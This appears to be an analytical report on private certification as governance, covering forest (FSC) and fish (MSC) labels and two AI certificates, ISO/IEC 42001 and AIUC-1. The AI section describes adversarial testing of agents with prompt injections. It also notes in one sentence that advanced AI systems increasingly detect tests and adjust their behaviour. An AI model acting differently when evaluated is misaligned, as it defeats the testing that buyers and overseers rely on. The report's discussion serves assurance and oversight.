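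Davies found two camps among the people consulted on intact forests. The larger camp thought the rule made certification uneconomic and drove forests out of the program. The smaller camp thought the FSC had never properly applied the rule and was giving way to commercial interests. Davies also reports a warning that the FSC could lose environmental members if it dropped the protections. Both camps agreed that the current approach wasn't working, though a respondent in Australia said it worked well there.

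The FSC answers its critics partly by pointing to its procedures. FSC (2025) describes a "chamber-balanced democratic governance system", and the chair of its board calls the diversity of its members a "superpower". The FSC has also tried to improve enforcement. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists investigations of transactions in high-risk supply chains, efforts to keep Russian timber out, and a Remedy Framework under which companies repair past harm to forests and communities. The members voted to evaluate a digital system that would track volumes of certified wood.

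These measures address Greenpeace's complaint about enforcement better than the critics' complaint about power. They would make it harder to sell uncertified wood under the FSC label, but they wouldn't change what happens when a company threatens to leave unless the FSC loosens the rule.

### Do democratic claims still matter?

The FSC's emphasis on democracy is less typical of private regulators than it once was. Dingwerth (2017) argued in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* that such regulators had come to rely less on claims about inclusion and open decision-making.

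Dingwerth argues that the first programs had to explain who had given them the right to make rules, because no government had. The FSC pointed to its assembly and chambers, and others copied it. In 2004 the ISEAL Alliance, an umbrella body for such programs, wrote many of the same principles into a code of good practice. By then, Dingwerth argues, private rule-making was familiar, and newer programs no longer had to defend the whole idea. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, for example, puts more emphasis on how fast its certified volume is growing.

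The other reason is that private regulators moved into areas where governments had already agreed on goals. On climate change, a private program can present itself as helping to carry out what governments have decided, so it has less need to justify its own right to decide.

Dingwerth found that older and newer programs describe themselves differently, but found it harder to tell whether the older ones had toned down their democratic claims over time. The FSC evidently hasn't dropped those claims, but it now makes the second kind of argument too. In March 2026, it told the presidency of the COP30 climate talks that certification could help countries halt deforestation by 2030 (FSC, 2026).

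Self-descriptions can't show what companies or campaigners believe. But Dingwerth's argument helps to separate the legitimacy of private certification in general from the authority of a particular program. Certification may have become so normal that hardly anyone questions it, which would be a form of cognitive legitimacy. That doesn't give any one program authority over its members, and it may even weaken that authority, since a logging company that leaves the FSC can join another program that buyers also regard as normal.

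### The FSC's standing in 2025 and 2026

The FSC's 171.4 million certified hectares are still fewer than the roughly 198 million implied by FSC (2019). Because the total reflects the loss of the Russian certificates, it doesn't show how the program has done elsewhere. Using figures from 2018 and 2019, Isman puts the FSC's share at about a tenth of the world's wood production and 4% of its forest area.

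In July 2025 the membership list had 671 members in the economic chamber, 332 in the environmental chamber and 277 in the social chamber. The chambers have equal votes despite their different sizes. Each chamber's membership was fairly stable from 2021 to 2024, though some environmental members worry that their numbers are dwindling.

The October 2025 assembly voted on 36 motions and passed 16. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber, which did not pass. Motion 28, on remedy for past damage, did not pass either. An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), had argued that the motion's extra requirements would delay benefits for communities in Indonesia. At an FSC forum in Jakarta that June, affected communities and other participants had asked for faster remedy.

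The dispute over intact forests isn't settled either. Motion 45 was supposed to replace the fixed limits "with immediate effect", but a working group still had to design companies' responsibilities. In its June 2026 report, the FSC proposed another new approach because the one it had tested in four countries took too much work to repeat elsewhere. It is also revising the principles and criteria that all its national standards are based on.

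By most of the markers, the FSC is still building support. It covers a minority of the market, and companies can choose a rival program that buyers accept. Its stricter rule probably drove away some members and risked driving away many more. Campaign groups are divided, with WWF working inside the program and Greenpeace International criticising it from outside.

The conduct of the rule's opponents looks more like the third phase. When they discovered what they had agreed to in 2014, they sought changes through votes of the FSC's assembly rather than founding another program. Through these votes they asked for studies in 2017, won an interim rule in 2022 and replaced the limits in 2025. Interholco, a timber company, welcomes the result in *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update Intact Forest Landscape conservation* (2025) as a way out of a long stalemate within the FSC.

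Members behave this way if they accept a program as the proper place to settle an argument. But these companies were also likely to leave if they lost, and everyone at the assembly knew it. The FSC changed the rule before most of them had to choose whether to stay, so their loyalty remains untested.

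## The Marine Stewardship Council and its environmental critics

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies wild-caught fish, gives environmental groups no vote, unlike the FSC, where Greenpeace International had one until it left. Yet MSC-certified fisheries land 18.4% of the world's wild marine catch, according to *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*, MSC's annual report for 2025–26, while the FSC's share of the world's wood is about a tenth.

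### A buyer among the founders

WWF, a conservation group, and Unilever, then the largest buyer of frozen fish, launched the MSC in 1996. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline (2019) explain in *Controversy over Voluntary Environmental Standards* that Unilever needed fish to sell in future, and that Greenpeace and others had attacked it for overfishing. WWF had campaigned for years to get governments to act, without success. WWF could make a label credible, and Unilever could make suppliers take it seriously. They made the MSC independent in 1999, partly because Unilever's competitors were unlikely to join a program that Unilever controlled.

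WWF had also helped to create the FSC, but the MSC's standard was much narrower than the FSC's. It has three principles: the fish stock must be healthy, the fishing must do little harm to other marine life, and the fishery must be well managed. At first it had no rules on working conditions. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline call it a stripped-down version of the FSC's scheme and conclude that Unilever got its way.

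The MSC also has narrower governance. Unlike the FSC, it has no assembly in which members vote by chamber. Its Board of Trustees makes the decisions, and the stakeholder council that came out of a 2001 governance review can only advise. Today's council includes people from fishing companies and from conservation groups such as the RSPB, a British bird charity.

### How the label spread

Few companies used the label at first. The British supermarket Sainsbury's adopted it in 2003, Walmart in 2006 and McDonald's in 2011, and the number of labelled products rose sharply after they joined. By 2017, certified fisheries landed about 12% of the wild catch.

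Governments helped the MSC gain legitimacy, partly by accident. The Nordic countries doubted that a private body should have a say over shared fish stocks, and they backed international rules that they hoped would replace the MSC. When FAO published guidelines for fish labels in 2005, the MSC quickly adopted them, which made it more credible and won over some of its opponents.

Fishers have had less to gain from the label than shops. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline cite research that found an average price premium of 13% for labelled fish in British shops, but several studies found no premium at the dockside. *Sustainable Seafood Labels Aren't Always What They Seem* (Cabico, 2026) reports a new study that also found that most of the retail price never reaches the people who catch the fish. Many fisheries therefore joined to keep customers who had started to insist on the label.

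The MSC still appeals mainly to self-interest. Strong (2026) reports in *MSC model highlights value of certification* that the MSC's new financial model suggests certified fisheries carry less risk and have twice the long-term economic value. Some fishers talk about the label differently. The president of Normandy's regional fisheries committee called it "a symbol of pride" after the local scallop fishery passed. But the MSC chose that quotation for its annual report, and fishers can be proud of a certificate without accepting that the MSC may make rules they dislike.

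### Campaigners who helped and then stood apart

Environmental groups did a lot of the early work of persuading buyers. Gulbrandsen and Auld (2016), in *Contested Accountability Logics in Evolving Nonstate Certification for Fisheries Sustainability*, found that the groups' market campaigns supported certification, although the MSC gave the groups little influence over how it was run. (Auld is the co-author of the forestry book.)

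The groups then demanded that the MSC answer to them for its decisions, which Gulbrandsen and Auld call external accountability. The MSC responded with internal accountability by reforming its procedures for assessing fisheries and hearing objections. These reforms could make certifiers more careful, but they didn't give the groups more power over what the standard required. In response, the groups worked to separate their campaigns from the MSC.

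An environmental group can campaign for sustainable fish without relying on the MSC. It can publish a seafood guide, using its own judgement to rate species green, yellow or red. An environmental group also founded the MSC's main competitor, Friend of the Sea, whereas the FSC's rivals came from industry and landowners. Friend of the Sea is cheaper because it relies mostly on public data. By 2015, the two programs each certified about a tenth of the world's seafood supply.

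The large retailers had already made their commitments by the time relations soured, and the label kept growing. A program apparently needs campaigners much more before the big buyers sign up than afterwards.

### What an objection can change

The reformed objection process is the main way for an outsider to challenge a certificate. Under the rules that Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline describe, certifiers score a fishery out of 100 on each of 28 indicators, which are grouped under three principles. To be certified, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle.

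Suppose a principle had only four indicators and the certifier gave a fishery 95, 90, 85 and 60. The average is 82.5, so the fishery passes, even if the 60 is for its effect on seabirds. An objector could stop the certificate by getting the 60 cut to 55, below the minimum of 60 for any indicator, or the 85 cut to 70, which would lower the average to 78.75, below the required 80. This is why objections argue over individual scores.

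The certifier publishes a draft for comment, then a final report with its decision. If someone objects, an independent adjudicator examines the certifier's work and can send it back. In a case about pollock from Russia's Sea of Okhotsk, the adjudicator asked the certifier to reconsider some of its scoring and to say whether changing one score between the draft and the final report had broken the rules (MSC's *Independent Adjudicator Remands Russia Sea of Okhotsk Pollock Fishery Determination*). WWF, one of the two objectors, withdrew after the fishery changed its plans for collecting data. The fishery eventually passed, with a stronger action plan.

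Objectors rarely stop a certificate altogether. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (2013) counted 19 objections in the MSC's first 15 years, only one of which kept a fishery from being certified. By then the label covered more than 170 fisheries. The count slightly understates what the objection process achieves, because a case like the Russian one counts as a defeat for the objectors.

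An objection to the Faroe Islands mackerel fishery did succeed. The coastal states had not agreed how to divide the total catch, so the certifier cut the fishery's management score below 60, and the fishery left the program.

### The krill case

The biggest recent dispute is about Antarctic krill, small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. The Norwegian company Aker, which takes about 60% of the krill catch, has had the label since 2010.

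The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of conservation groups, had objected to the certificate before. Megafishnet's *Aker BioMarine krill objection* describes ASOC's three complaints: the certifier should have assessed the whole krill fishery, not just Aker's ships; it had misapplied the MSC's procedures; and its scores were too high. The adjudicator quickly dismissed the first complaint because the MSC's principles allow a certificate even for a single vessel, but he asked the certifier to reconsider its scoring in light of additional research.

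The latest reassessment followed the usual process. An Aker executive told SeafoodSource that this takes 14 to 15 months and includes site visits, peer review and more than 300 scientific references (*Aker, NGO coalition to continue research collaboration*). The certifier decided in Aker's favour in February 2026.

WWF, one of the MSC's founders, objected, as did ASOC. WWF-Australia's *Mismanagement of Antarctic krill fishery putting whales at risk* (2026) argues that the fishery is depleting krill in particular areas where other animals depend on it. WWF wanted the certificate reviewed until the intergovernmental commission that manages the fishery agreed on more precautionary rules. WWF-UK also called for an immediate moratorium on krill fishing, including the fishing that the MSC's certifier had just approved.

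ASOC's *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery* (2026) says that a successful objection could change the certification or add conditions to it. The fishery got its new certificate in November despite ASOC's objection. Mongabay's *Antarctic krill fishery receives sustainability certification despite concerns* (2026) reports that conservation groups think the decision overlooks growing fishing pressure.

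The two sides were closer than this suggests. ASOC's director said the coalition disagreed with how the certifier had described the evidence, "not with Aker", and ASOC and Aker kept working together on research. Aker says it supports a protected area off the Antarctic Peninsula, which the conservation groups also want. The company and its critics were learning from each other much as Bernstein and Cashore hoped, but outside the certification program.

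An adjudicator decides whether a certifier has applied the standard properly to a particular fishery. The critics were mostly worried about the total effect of krill fishing on an ecosystem, and about governments' failure to agree on how to limit the fishing. The mackerel case shows that a fishery can lose its certificate when governments fail to agree, but only if that failure lowers a score enough. A critic who thinks the passing mark is too low has to get the standard changed.

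Some critics would reject any passing mark, so no reform of the MSC could satisfy them. In *Lost at Sea*, a Guardian column, Monbiot (2026) attacks the krill decision and also tells readers who want to protect the sea to eat no fish at all.

### Does consultation change the rules?

Critics can now seek changes to the standard through a public consultation, which the MSC opened on 8 October 2026 and which runs until 8 December. *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards* (Strong, 2026) lists the proposals, which include more rigorous assessment of harm to endangered species and the removal of "unnecessary complexity". Environmental groups, fisheries and assessors helped develop them. A second consultation should follow in April 2027 and the new standard in September.

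*Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven 2022) examines whether such consultations change the standards. It covers 7,945 comments from eight consultations by six organisations, on products from farmed trout to jewellery. The MSC is not one of the six. Two research assistants recorded what each comment asked for and whether the next version of the standard changed to match.

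| What the comment asked for | Share of all comments | Followed by a matching change |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker rule | 11% | 28.4% |
| A clearer rule | 23% | 14.2% |
| A stricter rule | 6% | 8.1% |
| All comments, including other types | 100% | 7.8% |

Requests for weaker rules were more common than requests for stricter ones and about three and a half times as likely to succeed. The result was 240 matches for weaker rules and 42 for stricter ones. Requests for stricter rules succeeded about as often as the average comment, so the organisations don't seem to have been especially hostile to them.

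Industry wrote two-thirds of the comments that had a name attached. With other factors held constant, though, its comments were less likely than others to be followed by a change, unless they asked for a weaker rule. Comments from campaign groups were neither more nor less likely than the rest to be followed by a change.

One consultation, on a farming standard, supplied 86% of the comments. Comments asking for weaker rules still had the highest success rate at five of the six organisations, which suggests that the pattern doesn't come from that consultation alone. The exception was the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies farmed fish and is the closest of the six to the MSC, though it received only 187 comments. The consultation on the farming standard was also about a draft, and a draft can lose some of its strictest rules and still be tougher than the standard it replaces.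 Van der Ven also couldn't observe private lobbying, or the kind of early drafting work that environmental groups have done for the MSC.

The study is still evidence against the idea that consultation can substitute for a vote, since about 92% of comments led to no visible change. In the FSC's assembly, by contrast, a campaign group that lost an argument could at least see how many votes it was short.

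### Market support without a shared community

The MSC got wide market support without first building the community that Bernstein and Cashore's third phase requires. This doesn't contradict the order of their phases, because they never said that the second phase needs such a community from the start. The MSC's founding does fit poorly with their account of initiation, in which hardly any buyers want certified goods, because one of its founders was a giant buyer.

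The MSC's record also fits poorly with the three-phase account's claim that self-interested support tends to stay in a small part of the market. Fisheries in the MSC program, including those still under assessment, land 72% of the world's commercial whitefish. But they land only about 14% of small open-water fish such as sardines and anchovies, and in 2017 over 90% of certified fisheries and their customers were in North America and northwestern Europe. Many of these fisheries may already have been close to the standard, as the theory would predict.

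The MSC argues in its defence that certification changes how people fish. It counts 675 improvements by fisheries in the last three years. British Columbia's trawlers, working with environmental groups, cut their accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90% before they were certified in December 2025. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline also cite a finding that certified seafood is three to five times less likely to come from an overfished stock, though this may be because well-run fisheries are more likely to apply.

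Support looks solid by most measures. Sales of labelled seafood rose by more than 10% in 2025–26, to 1.5 million tonnes, and a record 115 fisheries renewed their certificates. The share of the world's catch from fisheries in the program fell from 20.6% (MSC's *Annual report 2025 summary*) to 19.5%, while the number of fisheries rose. The MSC updates its catch data continuously, so a one-year fall may not mean much.

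Retailers such as Walmart adopted the MSC label partly to repair their reputations with environmentalists, and it can't do that for a product that WWF and ASOC are campaigning against, such as krill. In October 2026 scientists called for a boycott of krill products. Tomassoni (2026), in *Scientists Urge Consumers to Stop Buying Products Made From Antarctic Krill*, reports that major retailers were already taking them off their shelves, although Aker's krill was certified throughout.

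Supermarkets' support for the MSC label is probably much more stable for cod and tinned tuna than for krill capsules, which they can drop at little cost. They can't easily stop selling cod or tuna, and no other label for those products is obviously safer from criticism. But their support depends on campaigners continuing to tolerate the label, and the MSC has given campaigners few reasons to defend it when decisions go against them.

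Losing retailers would also directly reduce the MSC's income. Logo licensing supplied 93.2% of its £36.9 million income in 2025–26, compared with 76% of a smaller budget in 2016–17. Critics say this tempts it to be lenient, because it earns more when more fish carries the label. The krill withdrawals suggest a limit to that temptation, since the shops that pay for the label value it less when campaigners no longer respect it.

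## Certificates for AI management systems and AI agents

Retailers asked for forest and fish labels largely because campaigners pressed them to. Companies that buy AI systems have their own reasons to want a certificate. A customer-service chatbot might leak their clients' data or promise a refund they don't offer, and few buyers can examine the software well enough to know beforehand whether it will.

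Vendors can show such buyers two kinds of certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, while AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent. An agent is a program that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out, for example by searching files or making purchases. The company behind AIUC-1 also sells insurance for AI agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company behind the product

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint committee on AI wrote it. The two bodies' members are national standards organisations from 165 countries, according to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law-journal defence of private standards.

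According to CEPA, a think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 14001 for the environment, so the company sets many of its own targets. For example, a vendor that sells a chatbot to banks might list wrong answers about loans as a risk, check 200 answers a month, and fix the system whenever more than 5% are wrong. The auditor would look for evidence that the vendor does these checks and acts on the results. Another vendor could set its limit at 1% and would receive the same certificate.

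Private certifiers, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certifiers (ISO, 2025; IEC, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, turned these requirements into a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The British certifier BSI (2025) announced its UK accreditation in November 2025. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had announced an accredited certificate a year earlier, so certifiers were already approving large AI companies before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

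An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from SQS, a Swiss certifier, lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) runs a public database that alerts customers when a supplier's certificate is suspended or withdrawn. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

By the second half of 2026 the holders included AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Buyers need to check what each certificate covers. AWS's covered four named services. The Danish company Auditdata holds one for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. Unlike forest certification, which allows labels on the wood sold in shops, Auditdata's certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

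ISO's survey for 2024 doesn't show how widely ISO/IEC 42001 has spread. The summary in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) has figures for 16 standards, including 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The remaining evidence is company announcements, which over-represent well-known companies.

### AIUC-1 and the agent itself

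The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its founders came from Anthropic, and it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, according to a joint press release by AIUC and the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultant's listing, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so these counts date quickly. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) mentions a January 2026 revision that added controls for voice agents.

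Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says that certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, after they have chosen which agent to submit:

1. AIUC and the vendor gather policies and technical documents and look for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the vendor to close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with hostile inputs, such as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. It also looks for invented facts and leaked data.
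4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, the auditor must also examine production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then repeats the technical tests at least quarterly, and the wider review takes place once a year.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a vendor fixes the weaknesses found in testing before it gets the certificate. Sigman doesn't say what happens to a vendor that still falls short, or what would cause a certified agent to lose its certificate.

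KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification in August 2026 for aIQ Capture, an agent it built. Its release lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The voice company ElevenLabs and Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, are also certified. Fieldguide has been in the STAR registry since April 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026)).

AIUC-1 comes much closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to measuring safety, because testers attack the actual product. But even a large number of tests leaves room for many failures. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, and ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 in 14 risk categories. If an agent passes all of 900 tests, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about 1 in 300 similar ones, or about 330 in 100,000. With 5,835 tests and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 50 in 100,000.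 But if those tests were split evenly over the 14 categories, each category would get only about 417, and its upper limit would be about 720 in 100,000.

Most ordinary users don't attack an agent the way a tester does, so failures in daily use should be rarer than this. But a determined attacker may try things the testers never thought of. Another problem is that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper.

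### Who audits the auditors?

In *Schellman CEO*, Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), asked Fortune readers in November, "Who audits the AI auditors?" National accreditation bodies, which don't own the standard, audit the auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC does so for its own standard, AIUC-1.

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, thinks this matters less than AIUC's other roles. His *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that needed a good rating paid the agencies that gave it. By Sigman's description, AIUC also helps vendors prepare for a test that it then marks, which is another conflict of interest.

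AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. The argument has merit, and the FSC and the MSC have no similar incentive. But the incentive applies only to insured losses. If a vendor takes the certificate without a policy, AIUC collects a fee and bears no risk. AIUC also loses nothing when harm doesn't lead to a claim, for instance when an agent gives bad advice to somebody who never finds out. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how many certificate holders buy insurance and what it covers, and outsiders can't easily see either.

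Vendors choose their auditor under both schemes, and Isman's estimates for the FSC suggest that companies will pay extra for a lenient one. AIUC-1 limits this problem in one respect, because a vendor can choose who reviews its paperwork but not who tests its agent by attacking it.

### How they compare with forest and fish certification

Neither certificate has all five features of NSMD certification in full.

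| Feature | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority doesn't come from a state | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Standing arena for opposed interests | In part: national experts negotiate | Weak: one company decides, with advice from large firms |
| Authority comes from the supply chain | Yes, from business customers | Yes, from business customers and insurance |
| Tries to change what markets reward | In part | In part |
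| Verification, with consequences for failure | Yes | Verification yes, consequences less clear |

AIUC-1 differs most from the FSC in its arena. AIUC's consortium, which helps shape the standard, had more than 60 members when Schellman became an auditor and more than 250 by August 2026, all of them heads of security or similar at large companies. Most are the sort of people who buy agents, so they have good reason to want strict rules on leaks and break-ins. They have less reason to speak for a patient or job applicant affected by someone else's agent. A company can also help shape the standard it is certified against, as KPMG can, having joined the consortium when it got its certificate.

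ISO's process is broader, since experts from many countries have to agree. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including ISO's, and found that the people most affected by AI have the least say in all of them, with the partial exception of a UNESCO method for assessing impacts with public participation. Neither certificate has anything like the FSC's social chamber, and campaigners have no vote.

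The fourth feature is harder to judge. Most of what the two certificates cover is what a company buying an AI agent already wants, such as an agent that does not leak data. In this respect the certificates are closer to common accounting rules than to the FSC's rules on old trees.

AIUC-1 does go further in its rules on society, which are meant to stop people from using an agent for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten national security. Buyers gain little from these rules. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society sections because documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements there. The rules that protect outsiders may therefore be tested the least.

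### Why companies pay for them

Most of the evidence on motives comes from firms that sell audits or advertise their own certificates. It is still fairly consistent.

The first reason to get certified is customer demand. Sigman writes that large buyers increasingly ask about AI governance in their vendor evaluations, and that AIUC-1 suits organisations under pressure from customers or procurement teams. Zeltser, who has no commercial interest in the certificate, agrees that the clearest reason to get it would be buyers asking for it. The usual comparison is with SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. No law required SOC 2, but it became compulsory in practice for many vendors because big customers began to demand independent proof of security before signing contracts.

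Insurance is AIUC-1's distinctive attraction, but it is unclear how much it matters. KPMG and others discuss trust and testing in their announcements, and KPMG mentions insurance only when describing what AIUC does.

Expected regulation also encourages companies to certify, especially in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses similar subjects to the EU's AI Act, though the certifier DQS acknowledges that the standard doesn't by itself make a company compliant. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a separate standard for providers of high-risk AI. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards and small vendors to struggle with the cost. The EU has postponed some of the act's hardest obligations to 2027 and 2028, so a company that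 certifies now is partly preparing for rules that don't yet apply to it. Mueller and Yoo give another reason to certify in the United States, where a court may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

Companies also seek certification for their reputation, and their announcements emphasize being first or among the first. AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce ISO/IEC 42001 certification, KPMG was the first Big Four firm with AIUC-1, and ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company with it. Intercom, the company behind Fin, was "one of the first" companies of any kind. BSI's accreditation was also a first. Being first helps a company's reputation only while others don't have the certificate, so this motive will weaken as the programs grow.

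The standard may also be useful. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing risk, security and privacy. A company could value that practical benefit without caring who wrote the rules.

### Can buyers tell good AI from bad?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market for trustworthy AI hardly works. A company that spends heavily on safety can't prove it to customers, because a careless competitor can market itself in the same words. They borrow the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for any.

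Suppose a buyer would pay $100,000 a year for a carefully made agent and $60,000 for a carelessly made one. If the two are equally common and look alike, the buyer will pay at most about $80,000 for either. Being careful costs a vendor $25,000 but doesn't raise the price it can charge, so careful vendors give up, and the price falls towards $60,000.

If there is also a certificate that costs $10,000 and that only careful vendors can get, a careful vendor charges $100,000 and keeps $65,000 after paying for the care and the certificate, which is more than $60,000. But if a careless vendor can get the same certificate by tidying its paperwork, it will keep $90,000. Others will copy it, and buyers will soon stop paying extra for the certificate.

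As evidence, the paper cites a survey from 2026 that questioned 56 people who work in venture capital. Almost three-quarters of them (73%) thought that companies which handle AI more responsibly would probably do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% (about eight people) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and made up of investors, while the argument is mostly about customers, who may know more about the product they are about to install. The survey supports the modest claim that many people who would like to reward careful companies can't identify them, but it doesn't show that careful companies do better.

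The paper rates ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and credibility but "none" as a signal to the market. CEPA, however, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". CEPA has a point, since companies like Google and OpenAI presumably wouldn't have sought a credential that no customer had heard of. But once Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold it, customers can't use it to choose between them. They can use it to distinguish companies that have a working system for managing AI from those that don't, but for little else.

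The paper instead proposes tiered certification, like LEED's for buildings, with the higher tiers reserved for companies that can show their product helps people. That standard would be far more demanding than either existing certificate. The paper describes the proposal as a way to connect existing tools, and notes that leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence. The claim about evidence seems right for the lowest tier, but the higher ones need agreed measures of benefit, which the paper describes as immature. It also notes that certification may change nothing if buyers keep choosing by price, speed and brand.

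### The case for leaving it to private standards

Mueller and Yoo are much more optimistic. They claim only that private standards are better than the realistic alternatives, not that they are ideal. They argue that detailed government rules for a young technology will often be wrong, and that everyone must follow them until the government changes them. Private standards have to win users. People once expected Bluetooth to connect home devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range.

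Competition also constrains standards bodies, because participants can leave. When Tim Berners-Lee and other early web developers lost patience with the slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, they set up the World Wide Web Consortium.

The Wi-Fi example also shows the limits of the argument. A company that picks the wrong wireless standard soon finds out because its devices won't connect, but one that picks a weak safety standard may never notice, because somebody else bears the harm. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards against algorithmic bias, for example, may cost a company money without a quick return, and that companies may drift to whichever body has the weakest requirements.

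They answer that other forces counteract this. Governments may step in if private standards look weak, and existing law on negligence and discrimination already applies to AI. They also describe a case in which the industry moves to a lenient body while academics and civil society stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that adopted the lenient standard would then risk "immense public backlash".

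Something very similar has already happened in American forestry, with SFI as the lenient body and the FSC as the strict one. Mueller and Yoo are partly right, because pressure did improve SFI's governance, but the backlash didn't drive companies back to the FSC. The threat is even weaker in AI, because there is no stricter certificate with strong support from campaigners that companies would be ashamed to avoid.

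AIUC-1 is also an awkward example of the voluntary standards they are defending, which many parties agree on through an open process. ISO/IEC 42001 roughly fits that description. AIUC-1 is closer to what they call a de facto standard, which a single firm creates and which succeeds if enough of the market adopts it.

### A first phase with buyers already in it

Both certificates look mostly like programs in the first phase, initiation. Their best-known members seem to have been close to meeting the requirements when they joined. KPMG held ISO/IEC 42001 before it got AIUC-1, and UiPath had held it for about a quarter (UiPath, *AIUC-1 certification*). Intercom mentions the recognised certifications it already had. The process typically takes four to eight weeks, including fixes, which also suggests that most applicants need few changes.

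Testers probably found real weaknesses in the agents, and the vendors had to deal with them. But nobody has published before-and-after results showing how much safer the agents became, so the "low hanging fruit" that Cashore describes in forestry is the most likely reading here too.

Demand fits the first phase less well, because AIUC recruited buyers to help shape its standard, much as the MSC began with Unilever. The AI certificates lack the event that opens the second phase, a campaign against companies that refuse to join. Critics focus far more on developers' own safety frameworks.

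So far, AI certification programs mostly add to one another, even as the number of potential rivals grows. The Digital Trust Council paper also reviews IEEE CertifAIEd, from an engineers' association, and the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and Europe's new standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. Sigman presents ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary, and his employer and BSI each sell audits for both. In October 2026 the American accountants' institute (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, formed a partnership with AIUC (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The new service combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 in one review, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AI vendors seem willing to hold several certificates, whereas forest companies had to choose between the FSC and its rivals or pay twice.

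The order of events also differs from forestry's, because standards bodies and a startup moved first. If campaigners or academics later create a stricter program, they will have to persuade buyers who already have a certificate they are used to.

There is very little evidence of acceptance beyond self-interest. The nearest thing to moral language comes from KPMG, which introduced its certificate with the company value "We do what is right", in a joint press release with AIUC that also included the phrase "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG makes its money from audits and would gain if AI audits became normal. It may well be sincere, but the release can't show this, because a firm acting only from self-interest could have published the same text.

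How the two programs behave under strain would be better evidence, but neither has been strained much so far. AWS received its certificate in November 2024, so on the usual three-year cycle its next full audit is due in late 2027. AIUC's quarterly revisions could provide a test sooner if one adds a rule that is expensive for vendors and unimportant to their customers.

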